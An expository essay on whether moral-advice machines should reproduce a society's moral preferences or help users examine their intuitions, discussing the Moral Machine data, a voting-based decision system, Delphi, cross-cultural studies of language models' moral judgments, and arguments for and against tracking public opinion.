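# Should machines reproduce a society's moral preferences or help people step back from their moral intuitions?

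## The two aims and the terms needed to compare them

Engineers who build a machine to give moral verdicts or advice can aim to reproduce a society's existing moral judgments or to help people examine the moral intuitions their society has given them. The first aim comes mostly from machine ethics, the field that studies how to put ethical decision-making into computers and robots. The second comes mostly from philosophers who write about moral enhancement, the attempt to improve people's moral judgment and conduct. The following case shows how the two aims can lead to different results.

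A woman lives in a town where people expect daughters to nurse their ageing parents at home. Her father can no longer manage the stairs or his medicines. She has a job and two children, and she is exhausted. She asks a chatbot whether she may move him into a care home.

Suppose the developers wanted the chatbot to match local opinion. They surveyed the town, found that most adults think a daughter who can nurse her father ought to do it, and trained the chatbot to agree. Following the majority view, it answers that moving him would be wrong unless care at home has become impossible, though it may say this kindly and add advice about finding weekend help.

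A chatbot with the other aim starts by asking her questions, and it may never give a verdict. It asks what exactly seems wrong about the care home, such as whether her father would be unhappy there or whether the neighbours would talk. It also asks whether he has told her what he wants, and whether she would judge her brother in the same way. The chatbot succeeds if she examines her intuition properly before acting on it, even if she ends up more certain than before that her father should stay with her.

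Neither machine promotes care homes. A chatbot that pressed her to drop the custom would be doing something else, quite possibly reproducing the preferences of another society, such as the one its developers live in.

### The terms

Tracking is the design aim of making a machine's moral output match society's moral preferences, as the chatbot does when its answer follows the town survey. Distancing is the aim of helping a user suspend an intuition long enough to examine it, whether or not the user then keeps it. The questions about the neighbours and the brother serve this second aim.

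A societal moral preference is what the members of a society judge right or wrong in a kind of case, as measured and combined by a stated method. For example, seven in ten adults in the town might say, when asked a yes-or-no question, that the father should stay at home. The definition includes the method because the result can depend on it. A survey of the whole country may produce the opposite majority, and the wording and format of the question can also affect the answers. The best-known data of this kind come from the Moral Machine, an online game that showed visitors unavoidable car crashes and asked which outcome they preferred. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported about 40 million such choices in *The Moral Machine experiment*. The answers seemed to show that people want cars to favour some human lives over others. Bigman and Gray (2020) replied in *Life and death decisions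 of autonomous vehicles* that the game had produced this apparent preference by forcing people to choose between victims.

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that seems true to a person without conscious reasoning, often because of upbringing and culture. The woman's feeling that a care home would be a kind of abandonment is an example, because she had it before she had any argument for it.

Descriptive ethics studies what people believe is right, and normative ethics studies what is right. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Computational ethics*. "Most people here think she should keep him at home" is a descriptive claim, and "she should keep him at home" is a normative one. A tracking machine takes the descriptive claim as input and gives the normative one as output, so anyone who defends tracking needs to justify that step. A chatbot that only reported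 the survey result as such would not take that step, and might even help her reflect. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) suggest that their reflective assistant could make users aware of the common-sense view, without favouring it, so that they think harder where they depart from it. The same data can therefore serve either aim, depending on how the machine uses them.

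Two more terms come from moral philosophy. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Suppose the woman accepts the principle that children owe their parents care at home, but also judges that her brother, who moved to the city years ago, did nothing wrong. She can't keep both unchanged. She may decide that the principle binds only daughters, and then ask why it should, or she may become less forgiving of her brother. Reflective equilibrium seems a natural goal for distancing, but Awad, Levine and colleagues also want to apply the method to public opinion. In their computational version, researchers compare formal moral principles with intuitions measured in samples of experts and the public, and revise one or the other wherever they conflict.

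An ideal observer is an imagined judge who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. Some philosophers think this judge's reactions settle moral questions. In Roderick Firth's version, which Lara and Deckers summarise, the observer can also picture all the facts at once and is otherwise like an average person. Such a judge would know how the father would fare in each place and would have no personal stake in the housework or the family's reputation. No survey respondent meets that standard, and neither does the woman after an hour of good questions, though she may be a little closer to it.

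### Deciding, advising and teaching

How sharply the two aims conflict depends on the job the machine has to do.

In one Moral Machine scenario, a driverless car's brakes have failed. Staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills three passengers, one of them a boy. Some researchers argue that machines should not act on their own where people have reached no moral consensus, but Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a decision not to act has a moral dimension too. The car cannot avoid the choice, because doing nothing means staying on course. It also has no time to consult anyone. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) note in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that the system would have a split second to decide.

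Distancing can't help in that split second. It may help a good deal beforehand, when the people who write the car's rules and the officials who approve them have months to ask whether a preference for sparing a child over a pensioner holds up when examined. Software that allocates donated kidneys raises a similar problem, but with more time to decide. As Awad, Levine and colleagues explain, several allocations may achieve the same maximum number of transplants but give the kidneys to different people. A committee can review the program's choice, but the program still has to rank the options, and a list of searching questions doesn't give it a way to do so.

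An advisor is under no such compulsion. The woman will make the decision herself, so her chatbot can give a verdict, refuse one, set out considerations on both sides or ask her something. Its designers have to choose among these. Withholding a verdict has a version of the drawback Tolmeijer and colleagues identify. While she reflects, her father stays where he is, which is what the town wants. An advisor that only asks questions may therefore favour existing arrangements simply by taking up time. It also gives little help to someone who has already thought hard and wants an answer tonight. Even so, the woman can still make the decision, whereas the car has no person to leave it to.

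A machine tutor's success depends on how its pupils judge later, without its help. A tracking tutor would train children in the moral judgments their town shares. Parents and schools already do some of this, and a child who never learns what other people expect will have a hard time. A distancing tutor would give the same child practice in asking what supports those expectations. A tutor can teach both for a while, but eventually a pupil will ask why a rule applies to daughters and not sons, and the tutor must either repeat the rule or open it to question.

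Advice overlaps with teaching. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, contrast an advisor, which aims at right answers, with a mentor, which helps users develop their own practical wisdom. Yet someone who consults an advisor every week also learns from it, even if they learn only to keep consulting it. The choice between tracking and distancing therefore matters most when machines advise or teach. But much of the research on public preferences concerns machines that decide, and an argument that holds for a car with failed brakes may not hold for a chatbot.

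### Who proposes what

Noothigattu and colleagues make the most direct proposal for tracking a society's moral preferences. Because philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles precise enough to program, they propose to automate ethical decisions without such principles. Their system would learn a model of people's preferences from their choices, then have the modelled voters vote on each dilemma. It would hold a vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do. They also leave room for true ethical principles, if anyone establishes them. They have cars in mind and do not propose that chatbots should pass on majority opinion to people with personal worries. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later lists kidney exchange and assistance to judges among the possible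 uses of such methods.

The Moral Machine researchers make a more modest claim for the same data. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion but should know it, because people who find a car's ethics repugnant will not buy the car or tolerate it on their roads. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the team say engineers should not code the preferences directly into vehicles. They see the preferences as information that could help regulators anticipate a backlash or perhaps break a tie when experts disagree. Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan co-wrote both the voting paper and the Moral Machine study, so the two positions do not come from rival camps.

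On the side of distancing, Lara and Deckers want a Socratic assistant that questions a user's reasons and leaves the verdict to the user. Lara (2021) goes further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that AI could improve people's morality more than human teaching does only if it strengthens their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves. Volkman and Gabriels agree with much of this but find the assistant too bland. They object that the historical Socrates had a point of view, and they would rather give users several AI mentors, each with the outlook of a different wisdom tradition, such as Stoicism or Buddhism. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, have a related worry about machines that issue instructions, and they recommend advisors that inspire people to act morally over advisors that tell them how.

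Many proposals combine the two aims. Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, would let public preferences inform the design of driverless cars only after someone has screened them for bias. Awad, Levine and colleagues consider programming machines with what the public would believe if it were free of ignorance, confusion and prejudice, which amounts to tracking an idealised preference. These hybrids include the critical attitude of distancing, but the researchers do the critical work. A survey analyst can remove a prejudice from the data without any respondent reconsidering it. That may be all anyone wants for a car, but the woman in the town would perhaps get a better verdict without understanding the reasons for it any better.

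Tracking and distancing are not the only options. Lara and Deckers discuss an advisor that recommends whatever fits the values the user has chosen. It neither follows society nor prompts the user to question those values. Volkman and Gabriels mention a proposal by the philosopher Michał Klincewicz for a machine that would use arguments to persuade users of moral truths. Such a chatbot might contradict the whole town without helping the woman reach her own view.

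### Two neighbouring disputes

People often confuse the choice between these aims with the question of whether a machine can be a moral agent, meaning one that understands and can answer for what it does. Lara and Deckers argued in 2019 that it cannot. They imagine a man who finds creatures on a beach that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. If one spoke to him as he was about to boil it, he could be moved by this even though nobody had foreseen it. A computer, they argue, can only apply parameters that someone fixed in advance, and it lacks the emotional sensitivity that moral judgment requires. Readers who have used later systems may well doubt the claim about fixed parameters. *Limitations of Computational Morality* treats it as still open whether AI systems can acquire moral agency.

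Whether machines can be moral agents matters less than one might expect. Lara and Deckers raise five objections to handing moral decisions over to machines, and only one is that machines cannot be moral agents. Someone who rejects that claim can also answer their worry about programming errors, because a true moral agent might correct its own mistakes. The other three objections remain: people disagree about which values to build in, a machine that settles every question would halt moral progress, and its users would lose the skill of judging for themselves. Volkman and Gabriels point out that people can learn ethics from a book even though it is not a moral agent. Tracking does not require moral agency either. A car can follow a rule that came out of a vote without understanding voting, and Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines while deliberately setting the question of agency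 aside.

The other dispute is about whether moral truths exist. A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and an anti-realist denies this. Either can favour tracking or distancing. A realist may favour tracking because many people's views can be good evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors that individuals' moral mistakes might cancel out when a machine combines many people's views. Another realist will answer that a whole town can share the same mistake, which averaging would preserve, and will want the woman to examine the views she grew up with. An anti-realist may favour tracking, arguing that there is no further moral fact for the town to have missed, so a machine in a shared world should follow shared standards. But an anti-realist can also favour distancing. The woman may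 believe that care homes shorten lives and be wrong about the one she has in mind, or she may excuse her brother by a standard she would never apply to herself. Even if there are no moral truths, she has reason to sort these things out because she will have to live with the decision.

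## How machines are made to reproduce a society's moral preferences

To make a machine reproduce a society's moral preferences, developers have to question some group of people, compute something from the answers, and turn the result into verdicts. The best-known attempts date from 2016 to 2021. The Moral Machine measured preferences about car crashes, a voting system turned the same answers into decisions, and a program called Delphi was trained to predict people's judgments of everyday conduct. People now take their moral questions to general-purpose chatbots instead, but researchers still use the projects' data and methods, often to find out whose judgments the chatbots match.

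### The Moral Machine

The website opened in June 2016, and Awad and colleagues analysed the answers it had gathered by December 2017. In each dilemma, one outcome spared a group of one to five characters and killed another group, and the other outcome did the reverse. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

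Visitors answered dilemmas in sessions of 13. Twelve tested the effects of species, number of lives, age, gender, physical fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute. An age dilemma, for example, set young characters against elderly ones. In these twelve, the program also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. This design allowed about 26 million different dilemmas, far too many to study one by one. But because the program varied the attributes at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of one by averaging over the others.

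They called their measure the average marginal component effect. For age, it is the probability that users spared young characters minus the probability that they spared elderly ones, averaged over all the other attributes. It came to 0.49, which means that users saved the young about three times in four when a dilemma set young against old. It measures how often people chose the young, not how much more they valued them. Noothigattu and colleagues make the same point about a study of kidney patients. If people prefer the younger patient with a probability of 0.9, it doesn't follow that society values that patient nine times as highly.

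Users preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer, and both effects were larger than the one for age. The other six effects were weaker. Users tended to spare people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women and pedestrians, and they slightly preferred the car to stay on course. In comparisons of single characters, users were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, and they were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

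About 490,000 users also filled in a survey about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion changed the strength of some preferences but did not reverse any. Male users, for instance, spared women more often than men, though by a smaller margin than female users did.

Countries differed more. The researchers computed all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some former French territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had strong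 preferences for sparing women and the fit, and a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets. The preference for sparing people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, but it was weaker in poorer countries and in those with weaker legal institutions.

These figures describe people who chose to visit the site. To see how much that mattered, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education. The preferences kept their direction and order, except for the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. The more a country resembled the United States culturally, according to an international values survey, the more its visitors answered like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). Both checks suggest that the answers are more than noise, but neither can correct for whatever leads people to seek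 out a game about fatal car crashes.

The game's format also influenced the answers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they left out options such as driving slowly and stopping safely so that nobody could avoid the hard choice. The game also treated every death as certain and every character's age and occupation as known. The limited choice of answers is one reason the team opposed programming cars from these data alone, and Bigman and Gray objected to it too.

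### A vote among modelled voters

Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system from 18,254,285 of the site's comparisons, made by 1,303,778 visitors, whom they call voters. The system learns a model of each voter, combines these models into one, and applies the combined model to any new dilemma.

The model of a voter is a list of weights. The researchers describe each outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many boys or elderly women it involves and whether they are crossing legally. A voter's weights β say how much each of these numbers matters to that voter. The utility of an outcome for the voter is then

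U(x) = β·x + ε,

where β·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and ε is a random error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance ½. Economists call this a random-utility model. The error is there because people don't always answer similar questions the same way. It follows that the voter picks x over z with probability

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a number. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

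Suppose a voter's weights are −1 for every child killed and −0.4 for every pensioner killed. The average utility is −1 for killing one child and −0.8 for killing two pensioners. The difference is 0.2, and Φ(0.2) is about 0.58, so the model predicts that this voter will save the child over the two pensioners 58% of the time.

The program combines the voters' preferences by averaging their weights. For a new dilemma, it multiplies the features of each outcome by the average weights and picks the outcome with the highest total. Averaging in advance makes this fast enough for an emergency.

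Averaging voters' weights can produce a different result from a majority vote. If a second voter has the same weights as the first, and a third gives −1 to every death regardless of age, two of the three lean towards saving the child. But the average weights are −1 for a child and −0.6 for a pensioner, so killing the child scores −1, killing two pensioners scores −1.2, and the program lets the child die. The third voter's strong preference outweighs the two mild ones, much as it would if the program counted how often each voter would choose each outcome over many repetitions.

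### Why the voting rule matters

Combining preferences usually means choosing a voting rule, and different rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Suppose a car with failed brakes can stay on course (A), swerve left (B) or swerve right (C), and 100 voters rank these options as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
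| 25 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins, so the car stays on course, even though 55 of the 100 voters think this is the worst option. In pairwise votes, B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B gets 130 points, A gets 90 and C gets 80. So with the same votes, the car drives straight on under plurality but swerves left under pairwise majority or the Borda count.

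Another drawback of plurality is that removing a losing option can change which of the others wins. If a wall rules out swerving right, the 25 voters who preferred C move to their second choice, and B beats A by 55 votes to 45, although A won when C was available. Noothigattu and colleagues call a method stable if this cannot happen, and they consider stability especially desirable in a system that faces a different set of options each time.

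Their system avoids choosing between the rules by using a relation they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. When this relation puts all the options in a single order, the top option wins or ties under any reasonable rule. A rule is reasonable if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Plurality, Borda and several other familiar rules qualify. In the model with bell-curve errors, a swap-dominates b exactly when a has at least as high an average utility, so the system can pick the option with the highest average.

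The rules can give different results for the 100 voters because the theorem doesn't apply when neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. Forty-five voters rank A, B, C and none rank B, A, C, so B does not swap-dominate A. Thirty rank B, C, A and none rank A, C, B, so A does not swap-dominate B.

No single model of this kind could have produced those 100 votes, because it treats the population as one typical voter plus random error, whereas the table contains camps with different views. The Moral Machine visitors may well have been divided into camps too, but averaging their weights replaces those camps with one typical voter before any rule is applied. The theorem holds for that voter and does not establish which rule the 1.3 million people would have preferred. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest keeping several typical voters instead of one. They expect some gain in accuracy, but acknowledge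 that their theory would no longer cover the result.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* supports part of their approach. It replaces swap-dominance with other relations, such as one that ranks an option above another if a majority prefers it, and the same option still wins. It also raises the practical problem of preventing voters from gaining by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

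Noothigattu and colleagues tested the steps separately. With simulated voters whose true weights they knew, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had answered 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Real Moral Machine users had answered only about 14 on average. With the real data, the researchers checked whether the averaged model picked the same winner as a much slower Borda count over a sample of the individual models. It did in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging loses little information compared with the individual models. This test does not measure how faithfully the individual models represent people's preferences, and the researchers say they could not check the final choices against what all 1.3 million users would have chosen.

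They also describe a smaller application of the method that avoids some of these problems. Some of them used it with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

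### Delphi

Everyday conduct can't be described with a fixed list of features, as car crashes and food donations can, so a machine that judges it has to work from ordinary language. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi to do this. A user typed a short description of an action, and Delphi replied with a brief verdict, for example that it was good, rude or wrong.

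The training material, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The team compiled it from existing collections of judgments by crowdworkers, who are paid small sums for short online tasks. Some of the situations came from internet forums where people describe what they have done and ask strangers whether it was wrong. The researchers took a model with 11 billion parameters that already answered common-sense questions well and trained it further on these judgments.

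Delphi's training adjusts a model until its verdicts resemble those in the bank, without a vote or models of individual people. If the contributors disagreed about a kind of case, the model still gives a verdict, and a user who sees only "it's wrong" can't tell whether nearly everyone agreed or barely half did. The voting system keeps a model of each voter, so an engineer can count the dissenters.

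In return, Delphi gained sensitivity to differences in wording that nobody had written rules for. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It called throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

Delphi gave the same judgment as the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the examples from the bank that it had not seen in training. GPT-3, then among the most capable language models, matched them on 60.2%, but unlike Delphi it had not trained on over a million examples of the same kind. The test counted an answer as correct if it matched the crowdworkers' judgment, so reproducing a prejudice they shared would have raised Delphi's score.

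Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi was inconsistent and had absorbed widespread social biases. The public demonstration received more than four million queries, which helped to expose these problems. The team also used situations based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test whether Delphi's judgments were fair to different social groups, and released an improved version called Delphi+. They describe the system as a model of people's ethical judgments and not as an authority on ethics, although a reply of "it's wrong" doesn't read like a survey result. Other researchers used Delphi's predictions about what people would say as standards for other machines, for instance to steer game-playing programs towards socially acceptable behaviour and to help detect unsafe remarks in dialogue.

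### Whose judgments language models match

General-purpose language models acquire moral judgments from text and from later training, usually without anyone deciding which population they should resemble. Researchers therefore test for the resemblance afterwards, by asking a model and people the same questions and seeing which population's answers are closest to the model's.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 versions of language models, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025, with the Moral Machine website's visitors worldwide. Each model answered 5,000 or 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas in text form. Takemoto computed the nine effects for each model and measured their distance from the visitors' nine, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A model that matched the visitors on eight attributes and differed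 by 0.3 on the ninth would have a distance of 0.3.

Larger models gave answers closer to the visitors'. The distance fell by about 21% with every tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, and the reasoning helped small models most. Size alone accounted for only half of the variation, and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates for the size of commercial models. The data directly show only that larger models answer more like the average visitor to one website, but Takemoto takes the trend as evidence of more reliable moral judgment.

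*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found that many language models strongly favoured humans over pets and more lives over fewer, as people do. Some models reversed other human preferences, and some shared a human preference but held it much more strongly, with effects about 0.3 larger.

An average over the whole world may also fit no particular country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a study in which Jin and colleagues gave crash dilemmas to 19 language models in 107 languages and compared the answers with each country's measured preferences. Most of the models matched those preferences only weakly. This is consistent with Takemoto's finding, because a model can approach the global average while giving much the same answers everywhere. Such a model is a poor guide to a country whose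 people differ from the average.

For a developer who wants a model to track Hindi speakers' moral preferences, asking it questions in Hindi is evidently not enough. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' verdicts changed with the language, often considerably, but they generally matched human judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources or from people answering in their own language.

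Human judgments vary between language groups. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), participants who judged moral dilemmas also indicated which ethical principles mattered to them. All the groups rated virtue highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also gave great weight to rights and Spanish speakers to collective well-being, while Russian speakers leaned towards duty. The participants may not be typical of everyone who speaks those languages.

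Other researchers use national opinion surveys, which cover more familiar questions, such as sex before marriage, and don't depend on who visits a website. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with answers to the World Values Survey and surveys by the Pew Research Center. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-4o, often tracked the survey answers better. But one version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters tended to rate behavior as more acceptable when people rated it as less acceptable, as did a version of Qwen with only half a billion. Errors were largest on violent topics such as terrorism and wife-beating.

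*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models blurred the differences between countries and gave a rather liberal view, close to the values of rich Western societies. The models rated most topics as more acceptable than the survey respondents did. The study included GPT-2, released in 2019, so it is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. But the more recent comparisons by country and language also suggest that models reproduce some widely shared preferences fairly well and local differences much less well.

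A developer could try to correct this by giving the model a persona, which is a description of a particular kind of person to answer as, such as a retired farmer from Pakistan. But personas can shift the model's answers too far. The 2026 paper *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that social characteristics in a persona shift a model's moral decisions far more than the same characteristics shift real people's, and that political labels have the largest effect. A model told to answer as a conservative may therefore caricature conservatives. To address this, the paper limits how far personas can move the model's answers, without using the target country's survey data when the model is running.

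### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

Developers have also collected public preferences on purpose. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules with broad support. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible chatbot answers, and compared their rankings with its written rules for its models.

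A vote on a general rule shows the developer what people endorse in the abstract, but somebody still has to apply the rule to particular cases, such as that of a daughter who can no longer nurse her father. When people rank answers instead, the developer learns which ones they prefer in particular cases but has to guess why. People may also favor an answer for being clear or friendly as much as for its moral content.

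The Community Alignment Dataset is a much larger collection of the second kind. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes it as more than 200,000 choices between pairs of options by over 3,000 people in five countries. The paper applies a method closely related to the 2017 voting system. A program turns each text into numbers, keeps 15 dimensions that a human can interpret, and estimates how much each dimension matters to each participant. The analysis kept only the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 choices. For the earlier system, researchers had to list features such as age and legality beforehand. Here, software extracts the features from ordinary language, so the approach can be used for conversations as well as crashes. Someone still has to decide what to do when the modelled participants disagree.

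### Who stood for society

In these projects, "society" mostly means the people the researchers could reach. For the Moral Machine, these were visitors to a website. Among the 586,000 who gave usable details about themselves, 27% were women, and most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The pooled results also give more weight to countries with more visitors, and the countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. The voting system counts every visitor equally, so it is skewed in the same way. Takemoto's comparison is too, because it uses the pooled results as its standard.

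For Delphi, society meant the crowdworkers who gave the judgments and the forum users who had supplied some of the situations. The forum users influenced the result too, because people post about conduct that troubles them or that others have criticised, and rarely about what everyone around them takes for granted. In the food project, society meant the few dozen people with a stake in the donations. The group was narrow, but its members knew what they were deciding and would live with the consequences.

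Representative samples appear mainly in the opinion surveys and in Anthropic's exercise, whose participants were recruited to resemble the American adult population. Studies that use such samples usually collect less detail. Researchers running a national survey can ask whether something is justifiable, but they can hardly put dozens of variations of a case to every respondent. Awad and colleagues say they accepted volunteers because testing nine attributes on representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been close to impossible. A developer who wanted to advise the woman with the ageing father could probably find out from existing surveys what people in her country think about duties to parents, but would have to ask people in her town what they think about care homes.

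## Whether public agreement can justify a machine's moral verdict

Even if a survey shows that most people want a driverless car to save a child and let a pensioner die, it does not follow that the car should do so. The philosopher John Harris made this objection to the Moral Machine in 2020. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, quote his comparison with deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Hubert Etienne objected to using the Moral Machine's data to build a system that decides by vote. According to the summary in Rigley's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), he argues that visitors gave their first reactions without reasoning about what was right, and that adding up uninformed beliefs does not turn them into knowledge. He also argues that people handle moral questions by reasoning and debating, not by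 counting votes.

Harris and Etienne correctly argue that facts about preferences alone do not establish what is right. The same is true of other facts. For example, an icy road gives a driver a duty to slow down only if drivers ought not to endanger people. Defenders of tracking therefore need a further premise that connects what people prefer with what a machine should do. Four arguments include such a premise, and none requires majorities to always be right.

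### Legitimacy

1. The people who live under a machine's decisions should have a say in them.
2. A machine that follows their measured preferences gives them that say.
3. So the machine should follow their measured preferences.

Ariel Procaccia, who helped design the voting system, defends it in The Outline's *What would the average human do?* as a sign that democracy can help AI make ethical decisions. He says democracy works overall, even though people sometimes decide things he disagrees with.

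People should have a say in how driverless cars behave, because the cars endanger pedestrians who never chose to own one, and engineers have no special right to decide by how much. But answering a survey is a poor substitute for taking part in a decision. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) likens deriving moral rules from existing judgments to populism without democracy, because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to participate or debate. Visitors to the Moral Machine website heard no opposing case before they answered, could not propose a different rule, and cannot vote the result out. Many people who will share the road with driverless cars never visited the site.

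Democracies also limit majorities, as Paulo and colleagues point out, by letting a majority preference become law only if it respects constitutional rights. Researchers could meet these objections by surveying a representative sample and letting participants hear arguments first, and courts could strike out results that violate rights. But this process looks much like ordinary lawmaking, with the survey as one piece of evidence. A machine that follows the resulting law gets its legitimacy from the legislature, not from matching the survey.

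Harris also complains that the Moral Machine team ignored how carefully the law treats decisions about life and death. In 1884, English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to stay alive. Much later, a court allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, which meant killing the weaker one, but only after a complicated legal process. Paulo and colleagues reply that these were emergencies, whereas a legislature that writes rules for cars decides in advance about accidents it can expect, and may consult the public before changing the law. This is a good answer to Harris, but it only supports consulting the public and doesn't show that the legislature should do what the public prefers.

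The case for legitimacy is even weaker when the machine is an advisor. If the woman who asked about the care home moves her father there, she, her father and their family have to live with the decision, so the neighbours have little claim to a vote on it.

### Acceptance

1. A machine does good only if people are willing to use it.
2. People refuse to use machines whose ethics they reject.
3. So designers should make a machine's ethics match people's preferences.

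Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, call this refusal the ethical opt-out. They imagine that ethicists agree on a rule for cars that minimises casualties, even at the passengers' expense. If the rule puts people off buying the cars, nobody gains the safety the cars would have brought. People can opt out of other systems too, by declining to register as organ donors or, in American states that elect judges, by voting for candidates who promise not to use sentencing algorithms.

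Both premises are plausible, although much of the evidence concerns what people say they would do. In six online studies that Bonnefon and colleagues published in 2016, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good (abstract in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*). But most people would prefer not to ride in such a car themselves, The Outline reports.

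People approve of cars that protect the most people, but they want their own car to protect them. If machines should track public preferences because people must be willing to use them, designers should build the car people want to buy, even though those buyers consider it less ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni warn that manufacturers already have an incentive to put passengers first.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude only that policymakers need to know what people find acceptable, whether they then accommodate the public or try to persuade it. That seems right. Public opinion gives designers a reason to avoid rules that people find intolerable, but many other rules may remain, and public acceptance doesn't make any of them right. If buyers refused a car because it protected an unpopular minority as carefully as everyone else, designers would need to overcome that refusal, but it wouldn't justify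 changing the car. And the chatbot that the fewest people refused to use might well be one that agreed with every user, whatever other people thought.

### Humility

1. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct.
2. So no theory has a better claim than the others to be built into a machine.
3. A machine should therefore follow the public's preferences instead.

This was Noothigattu and colleagues' reason for proposing a vote. Philosophers' intuitions may be no more reliable than other people's. Paulo and colleagues cite Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of how cases are worded and ordered on moral judgments.

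But philosophers who hold different moral theories can still agree on what to do in a particular case. LaCroix and Luccioni note that rival theories often recommend the same act for different reasons. Jaques points out in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that moral and political theorists take the equal moral standing of persons as a starting point. An engineer can therefore be unsure whether consequences or duties matter more and still be confident that a car should not aim at poor people.

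Like philosophers, members of the public disagree about morality, as the Moral Machine's regional clusters show. If disagreement disqualifies moral theories, it should disqualify public preferences too, unless there is a reason to settle the public's disagreements by vote but not the philosophers'. Choosing a voting procedure is also a moral choice, because procedures differ in how much weight they give to strong preferences.

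A relativist, who thinks moral truth depends on a group's beliefs and practices, could defend tracking more directly, because a survey of the group would come close to measuring that truth. Paulo and colleagues mention Thomas Pölzler's view that relativism may be more convincing than belief in a single true morality. But engineers who accept relativism still have to decide which group to survey, and whether quick answers in a game are the beliefs that count. The woman with the ageing father belongs to a town, a family and perhaps a religion, and these groups may disagree.

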